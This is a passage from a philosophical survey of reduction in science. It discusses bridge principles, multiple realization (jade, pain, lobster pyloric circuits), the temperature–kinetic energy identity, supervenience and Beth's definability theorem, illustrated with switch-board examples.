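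Sober's discussion of probabilities raises a harder problem for the higher-level law. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, and that the chance of lung cancer is 20 per cent for smokers who inhale the first and 10 per cent for those who inhale the second. If three quarters of smokers inhale the first, the overall chance is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10, or 17.5 per cent. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that only a quarter do, the overall chance falls to 12.5 per cent. (These figures are invented to illustrate Sober's averaging.) The law about smoking in general therefore depends on how common each ingredient happens to be. Sober notes that if laws must hold equally at all times, it is doubtful whether a statement giving a figure like 17.5 per cent expresses a law.

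### Jade and local reduction

Kim raises a similar doubt about pain. He starts with jade, a name that covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists examine millions of jade samples, find that all are green, and then discover that all were jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but Kim thinks they would have none about nephrite, and so could not regard "jade is green" as well confirmed. In his terms, "jade" is not projectible, which means that observed cases do not support predictions about new ones as cases of a genuine kind do.

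Block illustrates the reasoning with a medical example. Suppose doctors have records of 50,000 people with arthritis, and ibuprofen helped all of them. Each of these patients also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If the records confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone who fits that description, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, although none of the records is about lupus.

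Kim's objection applies only when the disjuncts are too different from one another. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but green African emeralds are still good evidence about the colour of non-African ones, because emeralds are alike in the relevant respects.

Kim then uses this point against Fodor. If pain has different physical realizers in humans, reptiles and Martians, it is equivalent to a disjunction of those realizers. Fodor says the disjunction is too mixed to be a kind, so Kim asks why pain should count as one. Suppose psychologists have confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. This generalization holds because of how human brains work. Martian brains work differently, so Kim sees no reason to expect it to hold for Martians. Either the disjunction is a kind, in which case Fodor's objection to disjunctive bridge laws fails, or pain is not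 a kind, in which case there is no general science of pain that could be irreducible to physics.

Kim accepts the second alternative and proposes local reduction. His bridge laws have the form "if something is human, it is in pain if and only if it is in neural state N", with a different state for each species or type of structure. These laws hold in both directions within the species, so they suffice to derive the human version of each psychological law. Kim defends the biconditional by imagining an engineer building a creature with a certain psychology. The engineer needs to control both when the creature is in pain and when it is not, and a merely sufficient condition for pain would not allow that.

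Bridge laws restricted to one species may still be too broad. People's brains differ, and after an injury a person may recover an ability through a different part of the brain. Kim replies that neuroscientists look for the neural basis of psychological states across a whole species, and that they probably have good reason to expect enough similarity. Even if they were wrong, he says, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology. This is a large concession, because a link that holds for one brain during one week supports few predictions about new cases, and the purpose of a law was to make such predictions.

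Block had earlier objected that local reductions leave out what all pains have in common. Kim answers that all pains fit the same description of causes and effects, and that we can have a concept of pain even if it doesn't pick out a single property. His later account of reduction also starts from causal roles. Sober responds to the dispute by distinguishing several kinds of reductionism. Human pain may reduce to a neural state even if pain in general does not.

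### Replies to Kim

Fodor answered Kim in *Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). According to Block, Fodor calls jade a closed disjunction, because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade, and pain an open one, because creatures made of silicon could be in pain even if none ever exists. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, since an open list of possible realizers looks even less projectible than a short closed one.

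Fodor also argues that we have good evidence for regularities that hold across very different mechanisms, even though he admits he does not know why the world contains them. On his view, if pain supports predictions from one sort of creature to another, it is a kind, and no argument from jade can show otherwise. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes his title from Fodor's question and argues that Fodor wavers over what the independence of the special sciences means. It might mean that people could not discover or understand the higher-level laws through physics, or that the laws themselves are something over and above physics. Multiple realization supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

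Block tries to explain what Fodor leaves unexplained. His Disney Principle says that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that performs a given function. Teacups can talk in Disney films, but a real object needs a good deal of structure to talk. Things that perform the same function are therefore likely to be alike in other ways too. Evolution, learning and deliberate design then push things towards the functions that work. Eyes, for example, evolved more than once, but every eye needs some material that lets light through without scrambling it.

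Block concludes that a psychological kind may support predictions about some properties but not others. For example, Roger Shepard found that when animals or people learn a response to one stimulus, their tendency to give the same response to another falls exponentially as the two stimuli become less alike. If one step of difference halves the tendency, two steps cut it to a quarter. The pattern holds for pigeons judging colours and people learning Morse code, and Shepard showed that, on simple assumptions about a creature's needs, a sensible engineer would build the pattern into it. Block would expect to find the same pattern in the next evolved creature we meet, whatever its brain is made of.

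Other regularities depend on the details of the realizer. In the Second World War, some pilots in unpressurized aircraft felt pain that turned out to come from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Stimulating the lining of the nose can bring such pains back. This effect is probably a by-product of how the human nervous system is organized, so we have little reason to expect it in a creature with a different nervous system.

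Block therefore thinks that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties one wants to predict. Even jadeite gives slight evidence about nephrite, since two minerals that look alike may have other properties in common. This answers Kim's dilemma better than Fodor's reply does, but it raises a problem for both of them, because if kinds come in degrees, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a given bridge principle links kinds to kinds.

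### Functional sub-types

Michael Esfeld and Christian Sachse argue in *Theory Reduction by Means of Functional Sub-types* (2007) that if two physical structures differ in kind, they must differ in some of their effects, at least in some circumstances. The higher-level science can use those differences to divide its kind into sub-types, each matching one physical kind.

Bolts and electromagnets both lock doors, but a power cut releases the magnet and leaves the bolt in place. "Lock that fails in a power cut" and "lock that survives a power cut" describe locks by what they do, without mentioning steel or magnetism. If these are the only two sorts of lock, each description matches one physical mechanism, and a biconditional can link the description to that mechanism. We can then derive the general law about locks by ignoring the difference between the two sub-types. Similarly, different DNA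 sequences can code for the same protein, but Esfeld and Sachse point out that these sequences can still differ in their effects, such as how fast a cell makes the protein.

This improves on Kim's proposal because it keeps the general kind. Every lock belongs to it, and the sub-types differ only in further detail. But the account still needs an "or", since someone has to establish that every lock belongs to one sub-type or another. The differences between sub-types may also not matter to the higher-level science. An economist has little reason to divide money into sorts that burn and sorts that melt, even though this would bring the kinds of economics closer to those of physics.

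### Twenty million model circuits

Much of this debate relies on Martians and other imagined creatures, but neuroscientists have studied a real system. In lobsters and crabs, a small circuit of nerve cells drives the muscles of the pylorus, a part of the stomach that filters food. The cells fire in a repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the circuit in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004).

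Prinz and colleagues' simplified model had three cells and seven synapses, the connections through which one cell affects another. They chose five or six versions of each cell, which differed in how strongly various electric currents flowed through the cell's membrane, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right general order. They compared these with recordings from lobsters, using measures such as cycle length and the timing of each cell's bursts. Roughly 2 per cent of all the circuits, or about 450,000, stayed within the range found in the animals.

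Model circuits with almost the same rhythm could differ several-fold in the strength of the same synapse, and their membrane currents also differed widely. The models alone do not establish that living animals vary as much. But in 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured the same identified cell in different crabs and found that some of its currents varied two- to fourfold.

The circuits are a clear case of multiple realization on the broad definition used so far, but Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a higher standard in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They require that the things belong to the same kind in one science and to different kinds in another, and that the differences between them contribute to the feature they have in common. Painting a corkscrew red does not produce a second realization of a corkscrew, because the colour does not contribute to removing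 corks. They also require the lower-level differences to be more than the variation that the higher-level science already recognizes within its kind.

The pyloric circuits meet the demand for relevance well, since synapse strengths and membrane currents produce the rhythm. But they hardly meet the demand for different kinds, because they all have the same cells, the same pattern of connections and the same sorts of current, in different amounts. A neuroscientist could reasonably call them variants of one circuit.

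The many combinations of strengths that can give a neural circuit the same normal rhythm still make it difficult to state a bridge law. One set of equations determines which combinations produce the rhythm, so the link from strengths to rhythm is as good as the link from molecules to temperature. But no single strength or current corresponds to the rhythm as total energy corresponds to temperature, so the link from rhythm back to strengths has no comparably short description. A neuroscientist who knows that a circuit has a normal rhythm can rule out most of the 20 million combinations, but hundreds of thousands remain.

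### How common is multiple realization?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some reductionists now question whether mental kinds are multiply realizable. Its examples of the standard claim that they are include electronic states in computers and "green slime states" in extraterrestrials, so part of the support for that claim has come from imagined cases. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence is much weaker than Fodor assumed, and that multiple realization is not widespread and so cannot explain why there are special sciences.

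How much multiple realization matters depends on the kind of link. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one possible creature that has pain without a certain brain state is enough to show that pain is not identical to that state. Frequency matters more to anyone who wants to use bridge laws in research. If nearly all animals in pain share one neural mechanism, a law restricted to those animals covers almost every case a scientist will meet, and a hypothetical silicon creature is no practical objection to it.

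The imagined cases are also weaker evidence against bridge laws than they seem, because a bridge law has to cover only what the laws of nature allow. Block guesses that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could have the structure that thought requires, which would rule out a thinking cloud of gas even though we can imagine one. He calls this guess a shot in the dark. Until someone knows what thought or pain requires, nobody can list all the possible realizers or be confident that there are many.

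## Are bridge principles identities, laws of nature or conventions?

Even if a biconditional linked pain to some list of physical states without exception, we could still ask what kind of truth it was. Someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man, because of what the words mean. A length is one inch if and only if it is 2.54 centimetres, because people agreed to define the inch that way. Physicists had to discover by experiment that, roughly, a metal conducts heat well if and only if it conducts electricity well.

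### Nagel's three options

Nagel thinks a bridge principle could be any of three kinds of statement. It might state a connection of meaning, which anyone could see was true by analysing the two terms. It might be a convention, which scientists adopt by "deliberate fiat" to give an experimental use to a theoretical phrase such as "mean kinetic energy of the molecules", rather than to analyse what "temperature" already means. Or it might be a hypothesis about the world, in which case scientists need evidence for it and must be able to find out separately whether each of the two linked states is present.

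Nagel applies these options to the temperature postulate, which makes a gas's temperature proportional to its molecules' mean kinetic energy. He rules out a connection of meaning, since no standard exposition of the kinetic theory includes an attempt to establish the postulate by analysing its terms. It is harder to decide whether the postulate is a convention or a hypothesis. A thermometer measures the temperature of a gas, but no comparable instrument measures the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. If physicists can determine this energy only by using the postulate, they cannot test the postulate by experiment. But they can also set out the theory by first linking other molecular quantities to viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flow) and to the flow of heat. They can then calculate the mean energy without using a thermometer and check whether it is proportional to temperature. Nagel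 concludes that the postulate is a convention in some presentations of the theory and a hypothesis in others.

The kilogram went through this kind of change. In the 1790s the French defined it as the mass of a litre of cold water, so "a litre of cold water has a mass of one kilogram" was true by convention. After they adopted a metal cylinder as the standard, the same sentence became a claim that scientists could test, and they found it was very slightly false.

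Van Riel, in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model*, points out that conventions fit badly with Nagel's demand for evidence, since nobody has evidence for a convention. He suggests that Nagel's "conventions" are tentative assumptions that scientists cannot yet test independently. This seems right for temperature, because the word already had a meaning that scientists could not tie to molecular energy just by stipulating it. The French could define "kilogram" as they liked because it was a new word.

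Nagel moved in this direction in a 1970 paper. According to van Riel, he treats bridge principles there as empirical hypotheses, not arbitrary stipulations. He allows such a hypothesis to state either that two terms stand for the same property or that their extensions, the sets of things they apply to, are related in some way. The two extensions may coincide, as a biconditional link requires, or one may lie inside the other, as a one-way link requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these relations nomic, meaning that they hold by natural law and not by coincidence.

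Van Riel also finds the identity view in Nagel's 1961 book, where Nagel writes that a reduction appears to show that plainly different traits are "really identical". This is weak evidence, because Nagel is describing how a reduction seems to people who find it baffling, and his next sentence is about their mystification. His 1970 paper is a better guide to what he thought.

A bridge principle can be both an identity and a hypothesis, because it can state that two properties are the same even though scientists need evidence to learn that they are. Astronomers likewise needed observations to learn that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet.

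### The case for identities

Lawrence Sklar argued in 1967 that some reductions work by identifying higher-level things with lower-level ones. He says that light waves are not correlated with electromagnetic waves, "for they *are* electromagnetic waves" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the two were only correlated, two kinds of wave would travel together from a lamp to the eye, and physicists would have explained the behaviour of only one.

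The metals show why a correlation may not be enough. Copper conducts electricity well, so by the law connecting the two conductivities it also conducts heat well. This derivation is valid, but electrical and thermal conductivity are still two different properties. If temperature and molecular energy were related in this way, mechanics would explain why the pressure of a gas rises with its molecular energy, but not why its temperature rises too. If temperature is identical to molecular energy, there is no second property to explain.

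In 1972, Robert Causey made property identity a general requirement for reduction. According to Needham's *Nagel's analysis of reduction* (2010), Causey held that a biconditional expresses only a correlation and that a reduction must identify properties to give a genuine explanation. Needham objects that Causey never says what, beyond a true biconditional, would be sufficient for two properties to be identical, only that the identity must contribute to a successful explanation.

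Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, sides with Causey but admits that the usual test for distinguishing identities from causal connections looks question-begging. On this test, a causal connection needs further explanation and an identity does not, because an identity leaves no gap to bridge. But to apply the test, we already need to know whether there is a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, William Wimsatt advises scientists working on a reduction to treat apparent correlations as identities. This is a sensible research strategy because a single difference between the two properties refutes an identity, so researchers know what to look for.

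### Links that hold wherever the lower-level theory is true

Horgan (1978), in *Supervenient Bridge Laws*, defends a position between identity and ordinary law. He argues that bridge laws are true in every possible world (every complete way things could have been) in which the reducing theory is true, but that they are not definitions and need not reflect identities between properties.

If the temperature postulate were a further law of nature, independent of mechanics, it could be false while every mechanical premise stayed true. This would be the case in the imagined world where the energy of a gas grows with the square of its temperature. Horgan has to say that we can describe such a world without contradiction, although it is not really possible.

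His view fits multiple realization. A certain brain state could guarantee pain in every world where our neuroscience is true, even if octopuses feel pain without being in that state. Pain and the brain state would then be different properties, with a necessary link running only from the brain state to pain.

Two properties are harder to treat as distinct when the link between them runs in both directions. Bacon (1986), in *Supervenience, necessary coextension, and reducibility*, argues that if the laws of nature make two properties belong to exactly the same things, that can be a good reason to identify them. The reason isn't conclusive, because having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties, even though in every possible world a closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles.

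### Is temperature mean molecular kinetic energy?

The usual example of an identity is between temperature and mean kinetic energy, but it fails as philosophers usually state it. Needham points out that a gas has a thermodynamic temperature only at equilibrium, when its large-scale properties no longer change. A gas whose molecules all have the same kinetic energy has a mean kinetic energy, but collisions would soon make some molecules faster and others slower, so the gas is not at equilibrium and has no thermodynamic temperature.

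One could add that the energies must follow the pattern found at equilibrium, called the Boltzmann distribution. The number of molecules with energy Eᵢ is then

nᵢ = n₀e^(−Eᵢ/k_BT)

where n₀ is the number with the lowest energy, which we count as zero, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, the gas constant for one mole divided by the number of molecules in a mole. Needham objects that the definition is now circular, since the formula for the distribution contains the temperature T.

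He also finds temperature in the derivation of the formula. Physicists first derive a version with an unknown number b in place of 1/k_BT. They calculate from it that the entropy of the gas rises by k_Bb for each small unit of energy added. According to thermodynamics, it rises by 1/T. They learn that b is 1/k_BT only by equating the two results.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because we can describe the distribution without mentioning temperature. Suppose the possible energies are one unit apart, and each level holds half as many molecules as the level below. That is a Boltzmann distribution, and the ratio of one half fixes b. The molecular theory cannot supply the equation b = 1/k_BT. But that equation links a lower-level quantity to a higher-level one, so it is a bridge principle, and Nagel always said that the derivation would need one.

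Needham, by contrast, argues that if the links are extra premises, the reducing theory is the lower-level theory together with the links, and that combined theory already contains the word "temperature". He therefore thinks that physicists have integrated thermodynamics with molecular theory instead of reducing one to the other. This is partly a dispute about what to call the result, since both sides accept the same premises and the same derivation.

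Systems other than gases are a bigger problem for the identity. Radiation has a temperature, though it contains no molecules. The lithium nuclei in a lithium chloride crystal in a magnetic field also have a temperature. They behave like tiny magnets, and their temperature depends on which way they point, not on how fast they move. Needham adds the example of a melting solid, which he says gains mean kinetic energy without getting warmer. That example is doubtful, because in classical physics the energy that melts a solid loosens the bonds between its molecules and leaves their mean kinetic energy unchanged.

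Thermodynamics has a definition that covers all these cases. It equates absolute temperature with the derivative of energy with respect to entropy:

T = dE/dS

The general definition of temperature is a small amount of energy added at constant volume, divided by the resulting rise in entropy. For a mole of ideal gas whose only energy is that of its molecules' motion, each added joule raises the entropy by 3k/2E, where k is the constant in the gas law. If E is 3,741 joules, the rise is about 0.00333 joules per kelvin, and dividing one joule by this figure gives 300 K. The general definition therefore yields the temperature postulate, 2E/3 = kT, for a gas of this kind.

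The same definition works for magnets. Suppose there are 100 magnets, and each points either with the field or against it, which takes one more unit of energy. In Boltzmann's statistical account, entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements. There are 100 ways for one magnet to point against the field and 4,950 ways for two, so the second unit of energy multiplies the number of arrangements by 49.5. The thirty-first unit multiplies it by about 2.3, which adds less entropy, so the temperature is higher. Once more than half the magnets point against the field, further energy reduces the number of arrangements, and the definition gives a negative temperature. Mean kinetic energy cannot be negative, so temperature in general is not mean kinetic energy.

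A defender of identities could make a narrower claim, as Kim does for pain, and say that temperature *in an ideal gas at equilibrium* is mean kinetic energy. Needham replies that this would leave out what gases, radiation and magnets have in common. Physicists call temperature "absolute" because it does not depend on the kind of body that has it. Needham seems right, but a more general identity may still be available. If the S in the definition of temperature is Boltzmann's statistical entropy, dE/dS is a lower-level quantity that gases and magnets share. The reduction would then need a bridge principle linking statistical entropy to thermodynamic entropy, instead of one for temperature.

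### If the link is an identity, why does reduction have a direction?

Kuipers points out that the temperature postulate permits derivations in both directions, since replacing kT with 2E/3 turns the gas law back into the mechanical result pV = 2E/3. He thinks a genuine reduction to smaller parts should work in only one direction, so he concludes that the postulate is not the basic identity.

His replacement concerns pairs of gases, each already at equilibrium. It identifies their being in thermal equilibrium with each other, so that no heat would flow between them, with their molecules having the same mean kinetic energy. From this identity and the gas law, we can show that the pV of a mole depends only on the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, but not how. These premises allow pV to grow with the square of that energy, for example, so the reverse derivation fails. If we add the premise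 that at least one gas obeys the mechanical equation, we can derive both that all gases do and the temperature postulate.

Kuipers thinks it would be absurd to ask for an explanation of his new identity. But physicists can sensibly ask why no heat flows between two gases whose molecules have equal mean energy, and they can answer by working out how colliding molecules exchange energy. By Kuipers's test, this looks more like a connection that can be explained than an identity.

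Van Riel states a more general problem in *The Puzzle of Reduction*. Identity is symmetric, so if water is H₂O, then H₂O is water. Everything is also identical to itself. But if water reduces to H₂O, H₂O does not reduce to water, and nothing reduces to itself. It is therefore hard to see how reduction could be based on identity.

He answers that whether a reduction claim is true depends partly on the concepts we use to make it. Some sentences change from true to false when we replace one name for a thing with another. For example, a child may know that the morning star is bright without knowing that the evening star is. Similarly, "water reduces to H₂O" is true only if water is H₂O and the two concepts differ in the right way. In *From Water to H2O*, an earlier version of the idea, van Riel (2008) treats reduction as a relation among expressions, concepts, properties, and events or states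 of affairs.

This removes the contradiction, but it makes the direction of reduction depend on how we represent water. Some philosophers want it to depend on the world alone. In *Grounding, reduction, and analysis*, Bader agrees that reduction involves identities between properties, but uses grounding, the relation in which some things hold in virtue of others, to decide which identities are reductive. One could also give up the claim that reduction requires identity.

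The puzzle is less serious for Nagel, who was mainly concerned with reducing theories. Two theories can describe the same property and still differ in how much they explain. The gas law and the temperature postulate together imply one equation about molecules, while the kinetic theory yields the gas law, corrections to it for real gases, and laws about viscosity and heat flow. That difference can give the reduction a direction even if the link between temperature and energy is symmetric.

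## Is it enough that lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones?

Disputes about what kind of truth bridge principles are would matter less if a higher-level science could depend on a lower-level one without them. Many philosophers have therefore turned to a weaker relation, supervenience. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones if two cases cannot differ at the higher level without differing at the lower level.

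A board with three switches has eight possible settings, or micro-states. Each can be written as three digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so 110 means that only the third switch is off. The board's macro-state is whether a majority of its switches is on, which is the case in four micro-states (110, 101, 011 and 111). Two boards with the same micro-state always have the same macro-state, so the macro-state supervenes on the micro-state. Boards with the same macro-state can still differ in micro-state, as boards at 110 and 011 do.

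A single upward link is not enough for supervenience. If the first two of three switches are on, a majority is on. But neither board 100 nor board 011 has its first two switches both on, and their macro-states still differ, because only 011 has a majority on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) makes the same point using families. Every brother is a sibling, but of two people who are not brothers, one may have a sister and the other may be an only child.

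R. M. Hare used the term "supervenience" in 1952 for the relation between moral and natural properties, and Donald Davidson applied it to mind and body in 1970. The "cannot" in the definition can be stronger or weaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a dualist, who thinks that minds are not physical, can accept that the laws of nature rule out a mental difference without a physical one. Saying that the mental supervenes on the physical therefore does not by itself show that minds are physical.

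### Determination without reduction

Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson gave a precise version of the idea in *Physicalism* (1975). They wanted to say that the world is wholly physical without claiming that every scientific term has a physical definition. One of their principles, which *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism* (2000) quotes, is that everything concrete consists entirely of basic physical objects. This leaves open whether the physical properties of things settle all their other properties.

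Their second idea, determination, fills this gap. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, explains it using a class of structures that represent what is scientifically possible. If two of these structures have the same objects, and the physical terms apply to those objects in the same way, then all the other terms must also apply in the same way.

This is a form of global supervenience, which compares whole worlds rather than individual things. The difference matters because many properties depend on a thing's surroundings or history. A forger could copy an El Greco down to the last molecule, and the copy would still be a forgery. But two worlds that matched in every physical detail, including who painted what, could not differ in which paintings were forgeries.

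### Beth's theorem

A result in logic threatens this middle position. In 1953 Evert Beth proved that, for a large class of theories, if the lower-level terms fix another term, they can also define it. Hellman and Thompson discussed the result, but Butterfield complains that most later writers on supervenience neglected it.

The theorem concerns first-order logic. Its sentences are finitely long, and its words "all" and "some" range over things but not over properties. A model of a theory consists of a domain of things and a decision about which terms apply to which of them, such that all the theory's sentences come out true. Let T be a first-order theory whose vocabulary consists of lower-level terms and one further term, F. The theorem is then:

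Suppose that any two models of a theory T with the same domain and the same application of the lower-level terms also agree on the higher-level term F. Then there is a formula φ(x), containing only lower-level terms, such that T entails "for every x, x is F if and only if φ(x)".

The if-part expresses supervenience, which logicians call implicit definability. The then-part gives an explicit definition, which is a biconditional link.

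Suppose a theory of boards contains eight upward links, one for each micro-state. Four of them apply to states 110, 101, 011 and 111 and imply that a board in that state has a majority of its switches on. The other four imply that a board in any of the remaining states does not. None of the links contains "if and only if". But every board is in one of the eight states, so two models that agree on which switches are on also agree on which boards have a majority on. By the theorem there must be a definition, and here it is easy to find. A majority is on if and only if the first and second switches are on, or the first and third, or the second and third.

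The usual proof relies on a theorem by William Craig, which *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) presents alongside Beth's. Craig showed that if one statement entails another, then the first entails an intermediate statement that entails the second and contains only the vocabulary they share.

To apply Craig's theorem, we write out T twice, using F in one copy and a new term F* in the other. The lower-level terms fix what F applies to, so the two copies together entail that whatever is F is also F*. A proof of this uses only finitely many axioms, so we can rearrange it to show that the axioms used from the first copy, together with "x is F", entail "if the axioms used from the second copy hold, x is F*". Apart from x, the two sides share only lower-level terms, so the theorem gives a statement φ(x) in those terms that the first side entails and that entails the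 second.

So the first copy entails "if x is F, then φ(x)", and the second entails "if φ(x), then x is F*". The copies differ only in spelling, so the first also entails "if φ(x), then x is F". Together, its two conditionals give the biconditional "x is F if and only if φ(x)". For the boards, φ(x) could be "at least two of x's switches are on".

T contains the term F, so it is not the lower-level theory. The theorem turns the links a theory already contains into a biconditional, but someone has to find those links first.

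### What such a definition is worth

The theorem sets no limit on the length of the definition. Butterfield uses this against the common intuition that an animal's physical properties fix its mental ones but cannot define them. He argues that if a definition may run to a billion pages, nobody can be so sure that no such definition exists.

A board of 101 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ micro-states (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) in which most switches are on. In a language with terms for counting, "more than half are on" can replace a list of all these states, but most ways of grouping the micro-states have no such summary.

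A definable property also doesn't have to be a kind. Three switches have eight micro-states, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to divide those states into ones that have a property and ones that lack it. Each of these properties supervenes on the switches and has a definition. One of them is the property of being at 000, 110 or 101, which nobody would expect to find in a law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes a similar problem for the mind. Supervenience requires some lower-level difference, but not an important one, so it permits one man to be conscious and another not merely because only one of them is wearing aftershave.

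Butterfield takes reduction to be deduction with the help of suitable definitions, so where Beth's theorem applies, supervenience supplies the definitions that a reduction needs. A philosopher who thinks reduction also requires short or unified definitions can accept the theorem and still say that supervenience is weaker than reduction. Butterfield doesn't object to this, because he doubts that "reduction" has a single best meaning. But a definition too long to read wouldn't help a scientist. Van Benthem similarly suggests that an explicit reduction constrains us only if someone can grasp and use it, and he recommends studying how complex the definitions have to be.

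### Where the theorem does not apply

Beth's theorem requires agreement across different models. Agreement within each model gives a weaker result. Suppose every board in a factory has a lamp, and we know that either every lamp is lit exactly when a majority is on, or every lamp is lit exactly when a majority is not on. Within any one factory, boards with the same setting have lamps in the same condition. But if two factories have identical boards, their lamps may still be wired in opposite ways, so our theory entails that one of two definitions is correct without entailing which. Humberstone (1998) proves in *Note on Supervenience and Definability* that when one property supervenes on finitely many others within each model, the theory entails that some definition on a finite list is correct.

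Hellman and Thompson avoid the theorem in a different way, by denying that every model of a scientific theory represents a real possibility. A board with an endless row of switches shows how this can matter. Call the board full if every switch is on. The switches fix whether it is full. Suppose a language has one sentence for each switch and can join finitely many of them with "and", "or" and "not". No sentence of this language defines "full", because each mentions only finitely many switches and one further along may be off.

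Beth's theorem also holds for this simple language, and the board is not a counterexample. Any theory in the language that is true of all real boards also has an unwanted model, in which every switch is on and the board is not full. Only a sentence about all the switches at once could exclude that model. The switches fix fullness only if we set the model aside as impossible, and then the theorem no longer applies.

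According to Butterfield, Hellman and Thompson later gave a similar example from arithmetic. The sentences of arithmetic can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ordinary facts about addition and multiplication fix which of these numbers belong to true sentences, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks those numbers out. First-order theories of arithmetic also have non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. Models that agree about arithmetic can disagree about which of the extra numbers count as belonging to true sentences. It seems reasonable to exclude such models, since a physicist who uses arithmetic means the ordinary numbers. *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation* (2022) shows that reducibility can still follow from supervenience under extra constraints. For the endless board, requiring each higher-level fact to depend on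 only finitely many switches would be enough.

Butterfield notes that Beth's theorem fails for higher-order languages, in which "some" can range over properties. But van Benthem points out that if the theory is a single sentence, definitions in such a language are almost too easy to find. For example, we can say that a board has a majority on if and only if it has some property that satisfies all eight upward links. This definition contains no higher-level term, but it only repeats the higher-level theory with "some property" in place of the term, so it is a very weak sort of reduction.

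One could also allow infinitely long definitions. David Lewis thought that if supervenience holds, some correct translation must exist, though it might be infinitely complex. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, denies even this. The argument for an infinite definition assumes that the formulas to be joined together form a set, but if there is no limit to how many things a possible world can contain, there are too many formulas to form a set. Leuenberger argues that there is no such limit, since a world could contain any number of duplicates of a given object. This is a good objection to Lewis's general claim, but it has less force in science, where the laws of nature may rule out the largest worlds.

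### Fixed facts without higher-level laws

A science usually also has laws about what happens next. Van Benthem describes how Richard Montague treated determinism as a kind of implicit definability. In a deterministic theory, two histories that have the same state at one time also have the same state at any later time, so the later state supervenes on the earlier one. A deterministic law about macro-states likewise requires later macro-states to supervene on earlier macro-states.

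Consider two rules for changing the board. Under rotation, each switch takes the position of the one on its left, and the first takes the position of the third. Under copying, every switch takes the position of the first. The four micro-states with a majority on then change as follows:

| Micro-state | After rotation | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 110 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 | 000 |
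| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Rotation never changes how many switches are on, so it yields a simple macro-law: if a majority is on now, a majority will be on next. Fodor admitted that he did not know why regularities hold across very different lower-level states. For this board, at least, the explanation is easy, since rotation preserves the one feature the four micro-states share.

Copying yields no such law. A board at 110 goes to 111 and keeps its majority, but a board at 011 goes to 000 and loses it. Someone who knows only that a majority is on cannot predict which will happen. Yet the micro-state still fixes the macro-state at every moment, the biconditional definition of "majority on" is still true, and the lower-level rule has no exceptions. The definition would let us restate any law about majorities in terms of switches, but here there is no such law. So even when lower-level facts fix the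 higher-level ones, and we can define the higher-level ones in lower-level terms, there may be no higher-level laws.

One could try a statistical law instead. If the four micro-states are equally common, three quarters of the boards with a majority on will keep it. But if half the boards start at 011, only half will keep it. The proportion depends on the mix of micro-states, just as the overall risk from smoking depended on the mix of ingredients in cigarettes.

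A law can also hold for some states and not others. After one round of copying, every board is at 111 or 000 and further copying changes nothing, so the macro-law that failed at the first step holds from then on.

### When the dynamics respects the grouping

The general condition is that the dynamics, meaning the rule by which micro-states change, must respect the grouping of micro-states into macro-states. Let g(s) be the macro-state of micro-state s, and let u(s) be the micro-state that follows s. The condition is that, for any two micro-states s and t,

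if g(s) = g(t), then g(u(s)) = g(u(t)).

If this holds, each macro-state has exactly one successor, which we can find by picking any micro-state in the group and seeing where it leads. If it fails, two micro-states in one group lead to different groups. A law that uses only the macro-state must give the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Van Benthem calls this relation functional dependence and notes that such agreement is enough to guarantee that there is a function from one set of values to the other.

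Whether the condition holds depends on both the rule and the grouping. Suppose we group the boards by whether the first switch is on. The condition then holds for copying, because the first switch never changes. It fails for rotation, which turns the first switch off when the board is 110 but leaves it on when the board is 101. A scientist studying boards that copy should therefore track the first switch instead of the majority. Butterfield observes that good variables are often few and autonomous, meaning that their equations do not involve other variables, and that finding them can take imagination and luck.

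Physicists call the grouping of micro-states coarse-graining. For random processes, mathematicians call the corresponding condition lumpability. It requires that all the micro-states in one group have the same total probability of moving into any given group. John Kemeny, who had written about reduction with Oppenheim, set out this condition with Laurie Snell in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960).

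Suppose that at each step someone flips one of the three switches at random. From 111, a majority is certain to remain on. From 110, a majority remains on only if the person flips the third switch, which has a probability of one third. So majorities are not lumpable under this rule. But if we group the micro-states by the number of switches that are on, every state with two on has a probability of two thirds of going to one on and one third of going to three on. For states with none, one or three on, the transition probabilities also depend only on the number on, so this finer grouping does have a law.

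Temperature satisfies the condition in some circumstances but not others. In an isolated ideal gas, collisions leave the total energy of the molecules unchanged, so two such gases that start at the same temperature stay at the same temperature. But gases at the same temperature can react at different rates if they have different spreads of molecular energy. If the reaction releases heat, one gas warms faster than the other, so no law based on temperature alone can predict their later temperatures.

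## Can higher-level truths be deduced without bridge principles?

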